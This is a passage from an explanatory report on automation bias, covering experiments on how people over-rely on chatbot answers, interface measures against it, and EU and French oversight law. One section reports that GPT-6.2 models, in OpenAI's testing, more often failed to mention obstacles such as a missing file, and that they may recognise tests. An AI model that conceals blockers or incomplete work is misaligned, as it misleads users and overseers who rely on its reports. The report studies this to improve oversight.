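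Another drawback of warning people that "AI can make mistakes" is that the warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help them tell wrong answers from right ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2025) tested three interventions, including a written disclaimer, with 400 people who used a language model's advice. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

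When a system is accurate, a warning that makes people reject more of its output regardless of quality mostly leads them to reject correct work. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong, and a warning makes staff reject an extra 10% of all drafts. They reject 5 more wrong drafts and 95 more right ones. If they check the extra drafts instead, the firm loses only the time spent checking. A warning that names the likely errors, such as out-of-date prices, would direct staff to spend that time on the drafts that mention prices.

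Many organisations' rules on generative AI are closer to the general warning. Kim Björn Becker, Felix Simon and Christopher Crum (2025), in *Policies in Parallel?*, compared guidelines from 52 news organisations and found that they were converging on transparency and human supervision. The British government's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells civil servants to have "meaningful human control at the right stages". These principles are sensible, but an employee approving a document still needs to know which claims to check, what to check them against, and how much time the employer will allow.

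*Les risques de l'IA Générative* (2024), a 140-page guide from the French industry association Hub France IA, gives an idea of where companies look for solutions. Its chapter on remedies has about 13 pages on risks from the model, 10 on risks from data and three on misuse, including how to make sure users know enough to use the tools. Page counts are a crude measure, and technical fixes take longer to explain. Still, the documented failures in law and consulting happened because people didn't open the sources, and better protection of company data would not have prevented them.

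A more useful policy for a law firm would tell staff to open every cited judgment in a legal database and compare each quotation with the original. Skitka's results give some reason to expect that such specific instructions would work better than "verify all output". But she trained students in a laboratory by explaining errors to them, so her results may not apply to a written policy that staff might have read only once, on their first day.

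### How models fill the gaps in a request

People seldom write down everything an answer depends on. In 16 of 30 conversations about medical scenarios that Bean and co-workers examined, the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information. A human expert might ask for the rest. A language model can ask too, but it has usually been trained to produce the kind of reply that people rate highly. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Michael Zhang, W. Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi (2025) suspect that these ratings discourage clarifying questions. Raters typically judge a single reply, and a complete answer looks better than a question, even if the answer rests on the wrong interpretation.

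Omar Shaikh and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* that language models were three times less likely than people to initiate clarification. Without clarification, a model fills in missing details with whatever seems most likely given the wording and its training data. The response may not state this assumption, so the user sees an answer that appears to fit the question.

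In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Chenyang Yang and colleagues (2025) left requirements that mattered to users out of prompts, and models still met them 41.1% of the time. But underspecified prompts were twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. This could easily surprise a user who has come to trust a prompt. The prompt may work for months because the model happens to fill in the missing requirements correctly, then produce worse results when the supplier updates the model.

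Early guesses can also spoil the rest of a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information came over several messages. When the researchers combined the pieces into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original instructions, so breaking up the wording did not cause the drop. The models tended to assume the missing details, attempt a full answer too soon and stick to it after the user had supplied the facts.

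Clarifying questions help if the model knows when and what to ask. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) removed details from software problems. Letting models ask a simulated user for those details improved their performance by up to 74%, but the models had trouble recognising which problems were underspecified. In *QuestBench*, Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang (2025) tested models on problems that one question would make solvable. The best models usually picked the right question for school mathematics, but only 40–50% of the time for logic and planning, including on problems they could solve when given all the facts.

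These experiments used older models, and current ones are much more capable. But a model that can solve hard problems may still misunderstand the request. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgment, drawing on users' reactions, and carries less weight than a controlled test.

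Longer prompts are not a complete solution. Yang and colleagues found that adding requirements did not reliably improve results, because the requirements competed with one another and the models didn't follow them all. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* likewise advises developers to revise their prompts and standing instructions to avoid bloat. A detail is worth adding if a wrong guess about it would change the decision.

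All of these studies measured the model's answers. The evidence on whether users notice wrong assumptions in those answers is mostly indirect. For example, Anthropic found that people were less likely to point out missing context once Claude had produced a finished document.

### Obstacles that a model does not report

A model can also discover partway through a task that information is missing. Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to add up sales from 12 regional files, and the agent can't find one of them. If it reports the total for the other 11 without mentioning the missing file, the employee has no reason to look for a missing region. Accepting the total would be an omission error, much like those Skitka's students made when the aid was silent.

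OpenAI tested for this behaviour before it released two models in November 2026. It reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the models, covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI then substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

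This is good evidence that instructions to a model can affect how much a user can check. It also shows that a newer model can do better work but report it less completely, so users can't assume that an upgrade will improve the reports. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores on the other tests may also be a bad sign, because more capable models face harder situations and get better at recognising tests. OpenAI did not measure how often users accept the incomplete reports. The added instructions are part of Codex, so people who use the models through other software may need to write their own.

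### A request for a market summary

A manager at a British company that makes bicycle phone mounts has to decide how many to order for next year. The manager types "Give me a summary of the e-bike market" into a chatbot, which leaves at least six things unspecified.

| Left open | What the model might assume | What the manager needs |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The whole world | The UK |
| Period | The latest year in its sources, plus a forecast | 2023 to 2025 |
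| Measure | Revenue | Number of bikes sold |
| Product | Every bike with a motor | Pedal-assisted bikes |
| Sources | Press releases from market-research firms | Three industry reports the company has bought |
| Purpose | General background | Deciding how many mounts to order |

If the model chose what the manager had in mind 80% of the time on each point, independently, it would get all six right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If it got one wrong, the summary might correctly state that worldwide revenue is growing by 10% a year, but if British sales are falling, the manager would order too many mounts. A colleague who checks the growth figure against its source will find it accurate. To notice that it is the wrong figure to use, the colleague has to know what the summary is for.

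The manager could instead write:

> Summarise UK sales of pedal-assisted e-bikes from 2023 to 2025, in units, on one page. We will use this to decide how many phone mounts to order for next year. Use only the three attached reports and give a page number for every figure. If a year is missing, a file won't open or the reports disagree, say so at the top and do not estimate. List any assumptions you make. Priya Shah will check the figures before we order on Friday.

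The first three sentences remove the six gaps. The instruction about missing years and files follows the same idea as the one OpenAI added to Codex, and the list shows the reviewer assumptions that the model would otherwise have made silently. The studies above give some support to each of these measures, but none tested them together or measured how many bad orders they would prevent.

Naming Shah is meant to make one person answerable before the decision, and there is little reason to think it also makes the model more careful. For her to be answerable, the manager has to give her the three reports, an hour on Thursday and the authority to postpone the order. If the page has 12 figures and each takes two minutes to look up, she needs 24 minutes. She can use the rest of the hour to look through the reports for anything important the summary left out, and to ask whether sales of new e-bikes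 are the right basis for the order, since people who already own one buy phone mounts too.

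## Design measures that have been tested

Customers can assign a reviewer and write fuller prompts, but the company that makes the chatbot decides what appears on the screen before, beside and after an answer. Researchers have tested several changes to that screen intended to make people follow fewer wrong answers, and most work to some extent. A good test must also count the correct answers that people reject, because a screen that discouraged everyone from relying on the AI would reduce the number of wrong answers they follow too.

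### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing designs make users think before they can accept the AI's answer. Medicine used such measures before chatbots, such as a rule that doctors must consider a second diagnosis before settling on the first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to ask for the suggestion, wait for it or give their own answer first.

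| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole task right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Wrong AI suggestions lowered people's accuracy in picking the ingredient by 41 percentage points. Requiring people to stop and think recovered 19 of those points, but they still followed almost half of the AI's wrong choices and did no better over the whole experiment. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they probably did slightly worse when it was right, although the overall difference of two points is within chance.

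None of the forcing designs clearly beat the others. Participants found the system more complex with forcing, and those who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy demanding thinking, and from 50% to 37% among the rest. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are not clearly different from each other in groups this small. The result is therefore weak support for the concern that forcing mainly helps people who need it least.

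Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), some researchers have found that forcing can make automation bias worse. The paper mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who stop paying attention to prompts when they see too many.

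It is harder to make people think carefully about a long document than about a single choice. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, and another considered what would happen if a key step changed or failed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

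The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and the what-if group missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so the raw results don't show that either kind of question works better than none.

A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the main finding by ranking the four groups in exactly the opposite order of accuracy. It also implies that the tasks with planted errors were easier than the others, although participants did worse on them. The analysis may have estimated the odds of a wrong judgement instead of a right one. If so, the assumption questions more than halved the odds of a wrong judgement compared with no questions.

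Interviews with 12 more people suggest how the questions might help. Some interviewees went back to source material they had barely looked at, and one noticed that the AI was assuming information that was not in the task. Another said that the what-if exercise "interrupted my thought process", which is roughly the intended effect of a forcing design.

### Withholding the answer

A stronger measure is to give people the reasoning and let them work out the conclusion. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), the 400-person experiment mentioned earlier, compared this with two milder measures. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered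 again.

One group saw ordinary advice. The other groups saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the model's less certain words highlighted, or advice without the final answer. The table covers only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| | Ordinary advice | Reminder to verify | Uncertain words highlighted | Final answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed bad advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
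| Logic: rejected good advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Jars: followed bad advice | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| Jars: rejected good advice | 9% | 9% | 7% | 33% |

For the jars, any noticeable move towards the advice counts as following it, and advice counts as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate. Withholding the answer prevented the most overreliance on this task, but it also more than tripled the rate at which people rejected good advice. People had to do a calculation to find out what the AI was suggesting, and many apparently decided it wasn't worth the trouble. They also spent much longer on the advice.

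On the logic questions, the reminder was the only measure that significantly improved people's ability to follow good advice more often than bad. It had no such effect on the jar task when any move towards the advice counted as following it. A reminder takes almost no effort to add, but each participant saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a warning that never changes.

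Everyone in this experiment had to answer before seeing any advice, so people who go straight to a chatbot may follow bad advice more often than the first column suggests.

### Explanations

Explanations give readers more to check, but they can also persuade readers to accept an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Adding an explanation made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether they were right or wrong. It also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

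In five studies with 731 people, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Participants solved mazes with an AI's help. If the AI draws its route through a large maze, a person can see whether the line crosses a wall much faster than they could find the way out. This fits the earlier calculation of when a check is worth the effort, because the explanation reduces the effort of checking.

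Many chatbot explanations give the reader a reason to agree but no quicker way to check the claim. For example, a chatbot might recommend a supplier because of its "strong record of reliability". An explanation that a budget is £4,000 too high because rows 12 and 40 contain the same invoice is easier to check, because the reader can look at those two rows.

*AI Watchdog* reports an experiment in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when they saw part of its solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution. Leaving gaps for the reader to fill is therefore not obviously better than showing the whole solution. The paper also reports that people found it easier to check an AI's data analysis when the system broke the work into steps and assumptions they could edit.

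An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting itself. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained statements that could not both be true, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. These contradictions came from real chatbot text and were not added at random, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Readers will also have fewer contradictions to notice as models become more consistent.

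### Stated uncertainty and highlighted words

If people check answers when they feel doubt, they should check a chatbot's answers more often when it expresses doubt. Microsoft's (2024) review of about 50 papers lists first-person expressions of uncertainty among the measures that reduce overreliance, along with explanations designed to help people check answers and having the AI criticize its own answers. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim, who also led the Theta study, and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. People agreed with the AI less and answered more accurately when it began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The wording seems to matter, since impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

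In real conversations, expressions of uncertainty are only weakly linked to users questioning the answer. Biswas and Lin found that after an answer that expressed some uncertainty, the odds that users asked for evidence or confirmation, rather than carrying on, were about 10% higher, and the odds that they disputed the answer were about 4% higher. The uncertainty may not have caused these increases, since uncertain answers may concern less clear-cut questions, which users would have queried anyway.

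A chatbot's expressions of doubt save users effort only if they tend to appear on wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and it hedges on 100. If it hedges at random, a user who checks all 100 hedged answers will find about five errors. If 40 of the wrong answers are among those 100, the same checking can reveal 40 errors. Liu and colleagues say the main weakness of this measure is poor calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right.

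Highlighting is more precise in principle because it marks particular passages. Bo and colleagues based their highlighting on the probability the model gave each word or part of a word as it generated the text. But a low probability may mean only that the same thing could have been phrased differently. In the sentence "The spacious office costs £900 a month", a model might give "spacious" a low probability because "large" would also fit, and give "£900" a high probability even though the rent is wrong.

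On the logic questions, highlighting reduced overreliance but may have made people reject more good advice. It was also the least popular measure. Participants rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice, and their confidence rose more after wrongly following or rejecting it than after deciding correctly.

### Links to sources

In the Theta experiment, people relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones when the answers came with clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on right answers by more than sources did, but they also increased reliance on wrong ones. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned which answers had sources, so the result on sources is better evidence than their result on contradictions.

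This result seems to conflict with two cases from earlier sections, the student who was reassured by a link about talking to people in distress and the dermatologists who gave up correct answers because of citations. A link helps if the reader opens it and the page clearly supports or contradicts the claim. Otherwise it mostly makes the claim look credible. Kim's participants were asked only to find the right answer, whereas someone writing an email in a hurry may never open the link. In an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, participants rarely opened the links.

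The sources must also be good. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found many inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. A product could make checking easier by linking each claim to the exact passage that supports it, so readers don't have to search a 60-page report. The Theta experiment did not test this, but Vasconcelos's result gives some reason to expect it would help.

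### Showing people early errors

A product could show new users a few of its own failures. In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, seeing more errors lowered people's bids for an AI diagram tool, but a lower bid doesn't show that they could tell a good diagram from a bad one. It hardly mattered to them which diagrams the tool had failed on, so they seem to have learned that it fails quite often rather than where it fails.

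These participants had unusually good conditions for learning, because they earned $0.10 for each correct prediction of whether the tool would succeed and saw a summary of its record at the end. Few users would give that much attention to a welcome screen. Bahner's trainees, who checked more after seeing their aid fail, provide better evidence.

### A second AI as checker

All of these measures require more effort from people. Another AI could do some of the checking. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, other language models produced the traffic-light ratings, which seem to have helped doctors. The same doctors also saw the model's general accuracy, so the ratings may not account for all of the benefit. The main worry is that different models often make the same mistakes. A checking model may also accept what it receives without checking it, as people do.

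Liu and Gao tested this in October 2026, using language models that look for security flaws in computer code. The models received notes from a conventional analysis program about which safety checks the code contained. The researchers sometimes wrote false notes, claiming that flawed code had the check it lacked or that repaired code lacked the check that had been added.

False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model set-ups, and raised it in two. Judging by the models' answers, the difference may be because a model told that a check was missing usually looked for it and found it, whereas a model told that the check was present often moved on. One DeepSeek model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but perhaps as few as 28%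 of the false assurances.

When the researchers asked that model, in a separate step, to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances.

Instructions to be careful did not work reliably. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the code that the researchers had used to choose among four remedies. On new code, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted the false note did not help either.

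The remedy that worked best used a separate request to check every claim, then gave the auditing model a list of the claims that the code contradicted. In a test on new code, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes contained false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were true. An Alibaba model's accuracy under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant. The remedy doubles the number of requests, so it costs more and takes longer.

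The checker also wrongly refuted 45% of true warnings, compared with 2% of true assurances. A product that deleted every claim its checker rejected could therefore hide real problems. Marking those claims as contradicted keeps them visible, and in a preliminary comparison it improved accuracy about twice as much as deleting them.

An equivalent chatbot for people would send each factual claim to a separate checker with access to the sources and show the result beside the claim. Liu and Gao's results support separating the two jobs, but their users were language models working on code. A person might take a green tick as further assurance and stop checking the claim themselves.

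### When less overreliance means more mistakes

The jar experiment can be used to estimate when withholding an AI's answer does more harm than good. Suppose a person answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, would get 70% right without help, and makes mistakes independently of the AI's. Suppose also that when they disagree with the AI, they respond as people did in the jar experiment. With ordinary advice, they then follow 85% of the AI's wrong answers and reject 9% of its right ones. With the final answer withheld, they follow 57% of the wrong answers and reject 33% of the right ones.

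| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed, ordinary advice | 90 | 358 |
| Wrong answers followed, answer withheld | 70 | 280 |
| Right answers rejected, ordinary advice | 24 | 16 |
| Right answers rejected, answer withheld | 89 | 59 |
| Total correct, ordinary advice | 886 | 626 |
| Total correct, answer withheld | 841 | 661 |

These figures include cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start. In both columns, the measure cuts the overreliance rate from about 90% to 70%. With the weaker AI, it prevents 78 mistakes and causes 43. With the better AI, it prevents 20 and causes 65, which lowers total accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, even though the measure would look like a success in an experiment on overreliance.

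The general rule concerns the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. A measure raises accuracy if:

share of disagreements where the AI is wrong > rise in right answers rejected / (rise in right answers rejected + fall in wrong answers followed)

Here the right-hand side is 24 / (24 + 28), or 46%. The AI is wrong in 21% of the disagreements in the first column and 61% of those in the second. Most experimenters make the AI wrong about half the time, which makes friction look better than it would with an accurate model.

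Total accuracy isn't always the right goal. If following a wrong answer could kill a patient and rejecting a right one means ordering another blood test, the measure in the first column may be worth using. Each mistake the measure prevents would have to do more than about three times as much harm as each one it causes.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Users and task | Evidence |
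|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing before a suggestion | Fell in one experiment, no change in another | Probably rises slightly | Online workers changing meals; people judging violence risk | Moderate but mixed |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Lower than with what-if questions; no clear change against none | No clear change | Online participants reviewing drafts | Weak |
| Withholding the final answer | Falls | Rose clearly on one of two tasks | Online workers, logic and estimation | Moderate |
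| Reminder to verify | May fall slightly | No clear change | Same | Weak, and may wear off |
| Explanations | Rises, unless they make checking cheap | Falls | Public, factual questions and mazes | Good |
| First-person doubt | Falls | Unclear | Public, medical questions | Moderate |
| Highlighting uncertain words | Fell on one of two tasks | May rise | Online workers, logic and estimation | Weak |
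| Clickable sources | Falls | Falls | Public, factual questions | Moderate, if people open them |
| Early errors | Probably falls | Probably rises | Public, diagrams; trainees on a control system | Weak for chatbots |
| Separate AI check | Fell clearly for one of two models | No clear change | Language models auditing code | Moderate for models, little for people |

Clickable sources have the best results in the table, though those results come mainly from one experiment. Feedback had a large effect in the experiments with the public, but a chatbot can't provide feedback without data on whether its answers were right.

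### Why products avoid friction

Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analysed more than 100 studies and found that people dislike mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to Communications of the ACM. All three of Bo's measures made people rate the advice as less helpful, whereas Theta's explanations improved its ratings. A company that chose designs by user preference would therefore tend to keep persuasive explanations and drop anything that slowed people down. It would also usually lose more from a customer who switched to a quicker rival than from one who acted on a wrong answer.

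A better reason is that if a model is right far more often than its users, making its answers harder to accept can leave them worse off, as in the example above. Another is that even harmless delays add up, since a 30-second wait before each of 100 answers would take 50 minutes.

The major assistants mostly use measures that people can ignore. ChatGPT always displays a notice that it can make mistakes, and ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity can all link to sources. In 2023 Google added a button to its chatbot, now called Gemini, that runs a web search on an answer and highlights statements that the results support or may contradict. The button makes checking easy, but people who don't doubt an answer have no reason to press it.

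In the largest record of what assistants write, Biswas and Lin detected expressions of uncertainty in 62% of the answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot. When so many answers are hedged, users can't easily tell which ones to check. Perplexity is a search tool known for citing its sources, but about 40% of its answers with citation-like wording had no link or source in the record. Some of those sources may have been lost when users exported the conversations. The record ends in October 2025, so it may not describe current models.

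The permission requests in Claude Code were real friction, and Anthropic has now replaced most of them.

A compromise would be to interrupt people only when it is likely to matter. Liu and colleagues suggest doing so when users show behaviour associated with overreliance, such as pasting whole paragraphs without editing them. They have not tested this, and it might be easier to monitor the text itself. An email assistant could stop only at drafts that quote a price or a deadline, and show that detail beside the contract it came from. The user would then have one thing to check, which would take only a few seconds.

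## What the law requires and whether required oversight works

A company that fears losing customers to a faster rival has little reason to slow its customers down unless the law makes the rival do the same. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most direct attempt to legislate on automation bias, which it mentions by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found nothing in the Act's drafting history to explain why lawmakers chose only this cognitive bias.

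### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Most of these either help make sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire, or are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

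Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who shared the task made no detectable difference in Skitka's crew experiment. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

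A duty to make people aware of automation bias is weaker than a duty to reduce it. A provider might try to meet the awareness duty with a paragraph in the manual, but such general warnings have had little effect in experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier also object to how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable awareness, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets and how much time they have. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on research about the bias and to hold both parties accountable.

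According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions that come with a high-risk system must include the accuracy deployers can expect, the known circumstances that may affect it, and the oversight measures. The accuracy figure would help a deployer decide whether checking is worth the effort, but the circumstances may be more useful to the person who has to choose which answers to check.

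Deployers have their own duties under Article 26, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must follow the system's instructions, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The reviewer with 20 hours of checking in an eight-hour day arguably lacks that support, but the Act sets no minimum time per case, so a regulator or court would have to decide.

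Article 4, on AI literacy, applies much more widely. It originally required all providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this to a duty to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy. Its recitals explain that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

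Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that the duty covers chatbots and organisations of any size, but that employers don't have to use a standard course, obtain certificates or guarantee any level of knowledge. A lack of literacy may still count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results. The suggested training covers general opportunities and risks, technical aspects and role-specific topics, but doesn't mention automation bias. An employer could therefore follow the guidance without explaining the specific errors people make, which was the training that helped most in Skitka's experiment.

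### Later deadlines and other changes

| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, in weaker form |
| High-risk duties for listed sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* notes that both later dates also apply to the deployer duties. Articles 13 and 14 therefore don't yet bind anyone, and there is no enforcement record to judge them by.

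The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. Engineers need those standards to assess oversight, because the phrase "effectively overseen" does not specify anything to measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but checking whether people press it when they should requires testing them on cases with known errors, which costs far more.

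The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it may reduce the number of products to which the article applies. AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a "safety component", which means that it fulfils a safety function or that its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. Under the amended definition, a component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. AI that only assists the user, improves efficiency or adds convenience is therefore not a safety component unless its failure would be dangerous. Providers who conclude that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk must still document that conclusion, but they now have less information to register.

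### Everyday uses of chatbots

Most of what people do with chatbots is not high-risk under the Act. The last column gives the main reason in each case.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a chatbot about a rash at home | No | Deployer duties exclude private use |
| Drafting replies to customers | No | Not a listed use |
| A lawyer searching for past cases | No | The list covers tools for courts, not for lawyers |
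| A consultant writing a report for a ministry | No | Not a listed use |
| An employer ranking applicants with software sold for that purpose | Yes | Recruitment is listed |
| A bank scoring a borrower | Yes | Credit assessment is listed |
| A judge applying the law with a tool built for courts | Usually | Exceptions exist for narrow or preparatory tasks |

Article 14 would probably not have covered Mata's lawyers, Deloitte's consultants or the West Midlands officers even if they had worked in the EU. Their employers would have had few obligations beyond the literacy duty. According to the European Commission, chatbot makers must also ensure that people know they are interacting with AI, but people who choose to use ChatGPT already know this.

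The law is harder to apply when an ordinary chatbot is used in a listed area. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intends, and the maker of a general chatbot can state that it is not for recruitment. However, under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that sets up a chatbot to rank all its applicants could therefore become responsible for designing proper oversight. It is less clear whether this applies to a manager who pastes in two CVs and asks which is better. According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission's published guidelines on classification are still a draft.

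### Decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

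Under 2018 guidelines from European data-protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee approve every decision. The human involvement must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Cigna's doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, would probably not meet that standard.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to consumers with poor scores.

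The judges worried that people would otherwise have no protection. Only SCHUFA could explain the score, but it would not have made a decision, and the lender could say that its own staff had decided. Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position must qualify for one of the Article 22 exceptions and give people the safeguards that come with it.

The ruling applies whether or not the lender's reliance on the score is reasonable. Suppose a lender refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with poor scores. It draws strongly on the score, but it may have read every file and had good grounds for each refusal. The high agreement rate therefore can't establish overreliance, but under this ruling it can help establish who owes the applicant an explanation. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells AI-generated ratings of job applicants, if employers nearly always follow them. It wouldn't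 help someone reading an ordinary chatbot answer, because such an answer doesn't usually determine a decision about anyone.

The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these are in a separate part of the Omnibus package that is still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### French law

France restricted automated decisions long before the GDPR, in its data-protection law of 1978. Under what is now Article 47 of that law, a court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may not be based on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of their personality. As worded, this ban isn't limited to decisions based solely on such processing, so a judge couldn't make a personality score an acceptable basis for a sentence just by signing the judgment.

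The ban is narrower than summaries often suggest. Software that displays the average compensation for a knee injury doesn't evaluate anyone's personality, so the ban mostly doesn't cover the *effet moutonnier* (herd effect) that French lawyers feared. A 2019 law came closer to addressing that fear by prohibiting the reuse of judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide, with penalties of up to five years in prison. A company may not publish how often a particular judge refuses a claim, but it may still publish the average for all judges, which judges might be tempted to follow.

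French public bodies can make some decisions by algorithm alone if they can explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked in their case. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council added that these bodies can't rely solely on algorithms that may revise their own rules without the body's control. An agency therefore probably couldn't lawfully let a language model decide benefit claims by itself. If an official approved the model's drafts, the strictest rules would no longer apply, and it would again matter whether the official really reviewed the drafts.

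In 2017 the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, ordered the higher education ministry to stop deciding university admissions solely by algorithm, after finding that software allocated places on non-selective courses without human intervention. In a report that December, *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?* ("How can humans keep the upper hand?"), it warned more broadly that decision support could lead to excessive trust and a loss of responsibility. It proposed a principle of vigilance, under which everyone involved, from the designer to the user, would regularly question how the algorithm works. This would involve more people than Article 22 does, but the CNIL had no experimental evidence that they would keep it up.

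### Checking what goes to court

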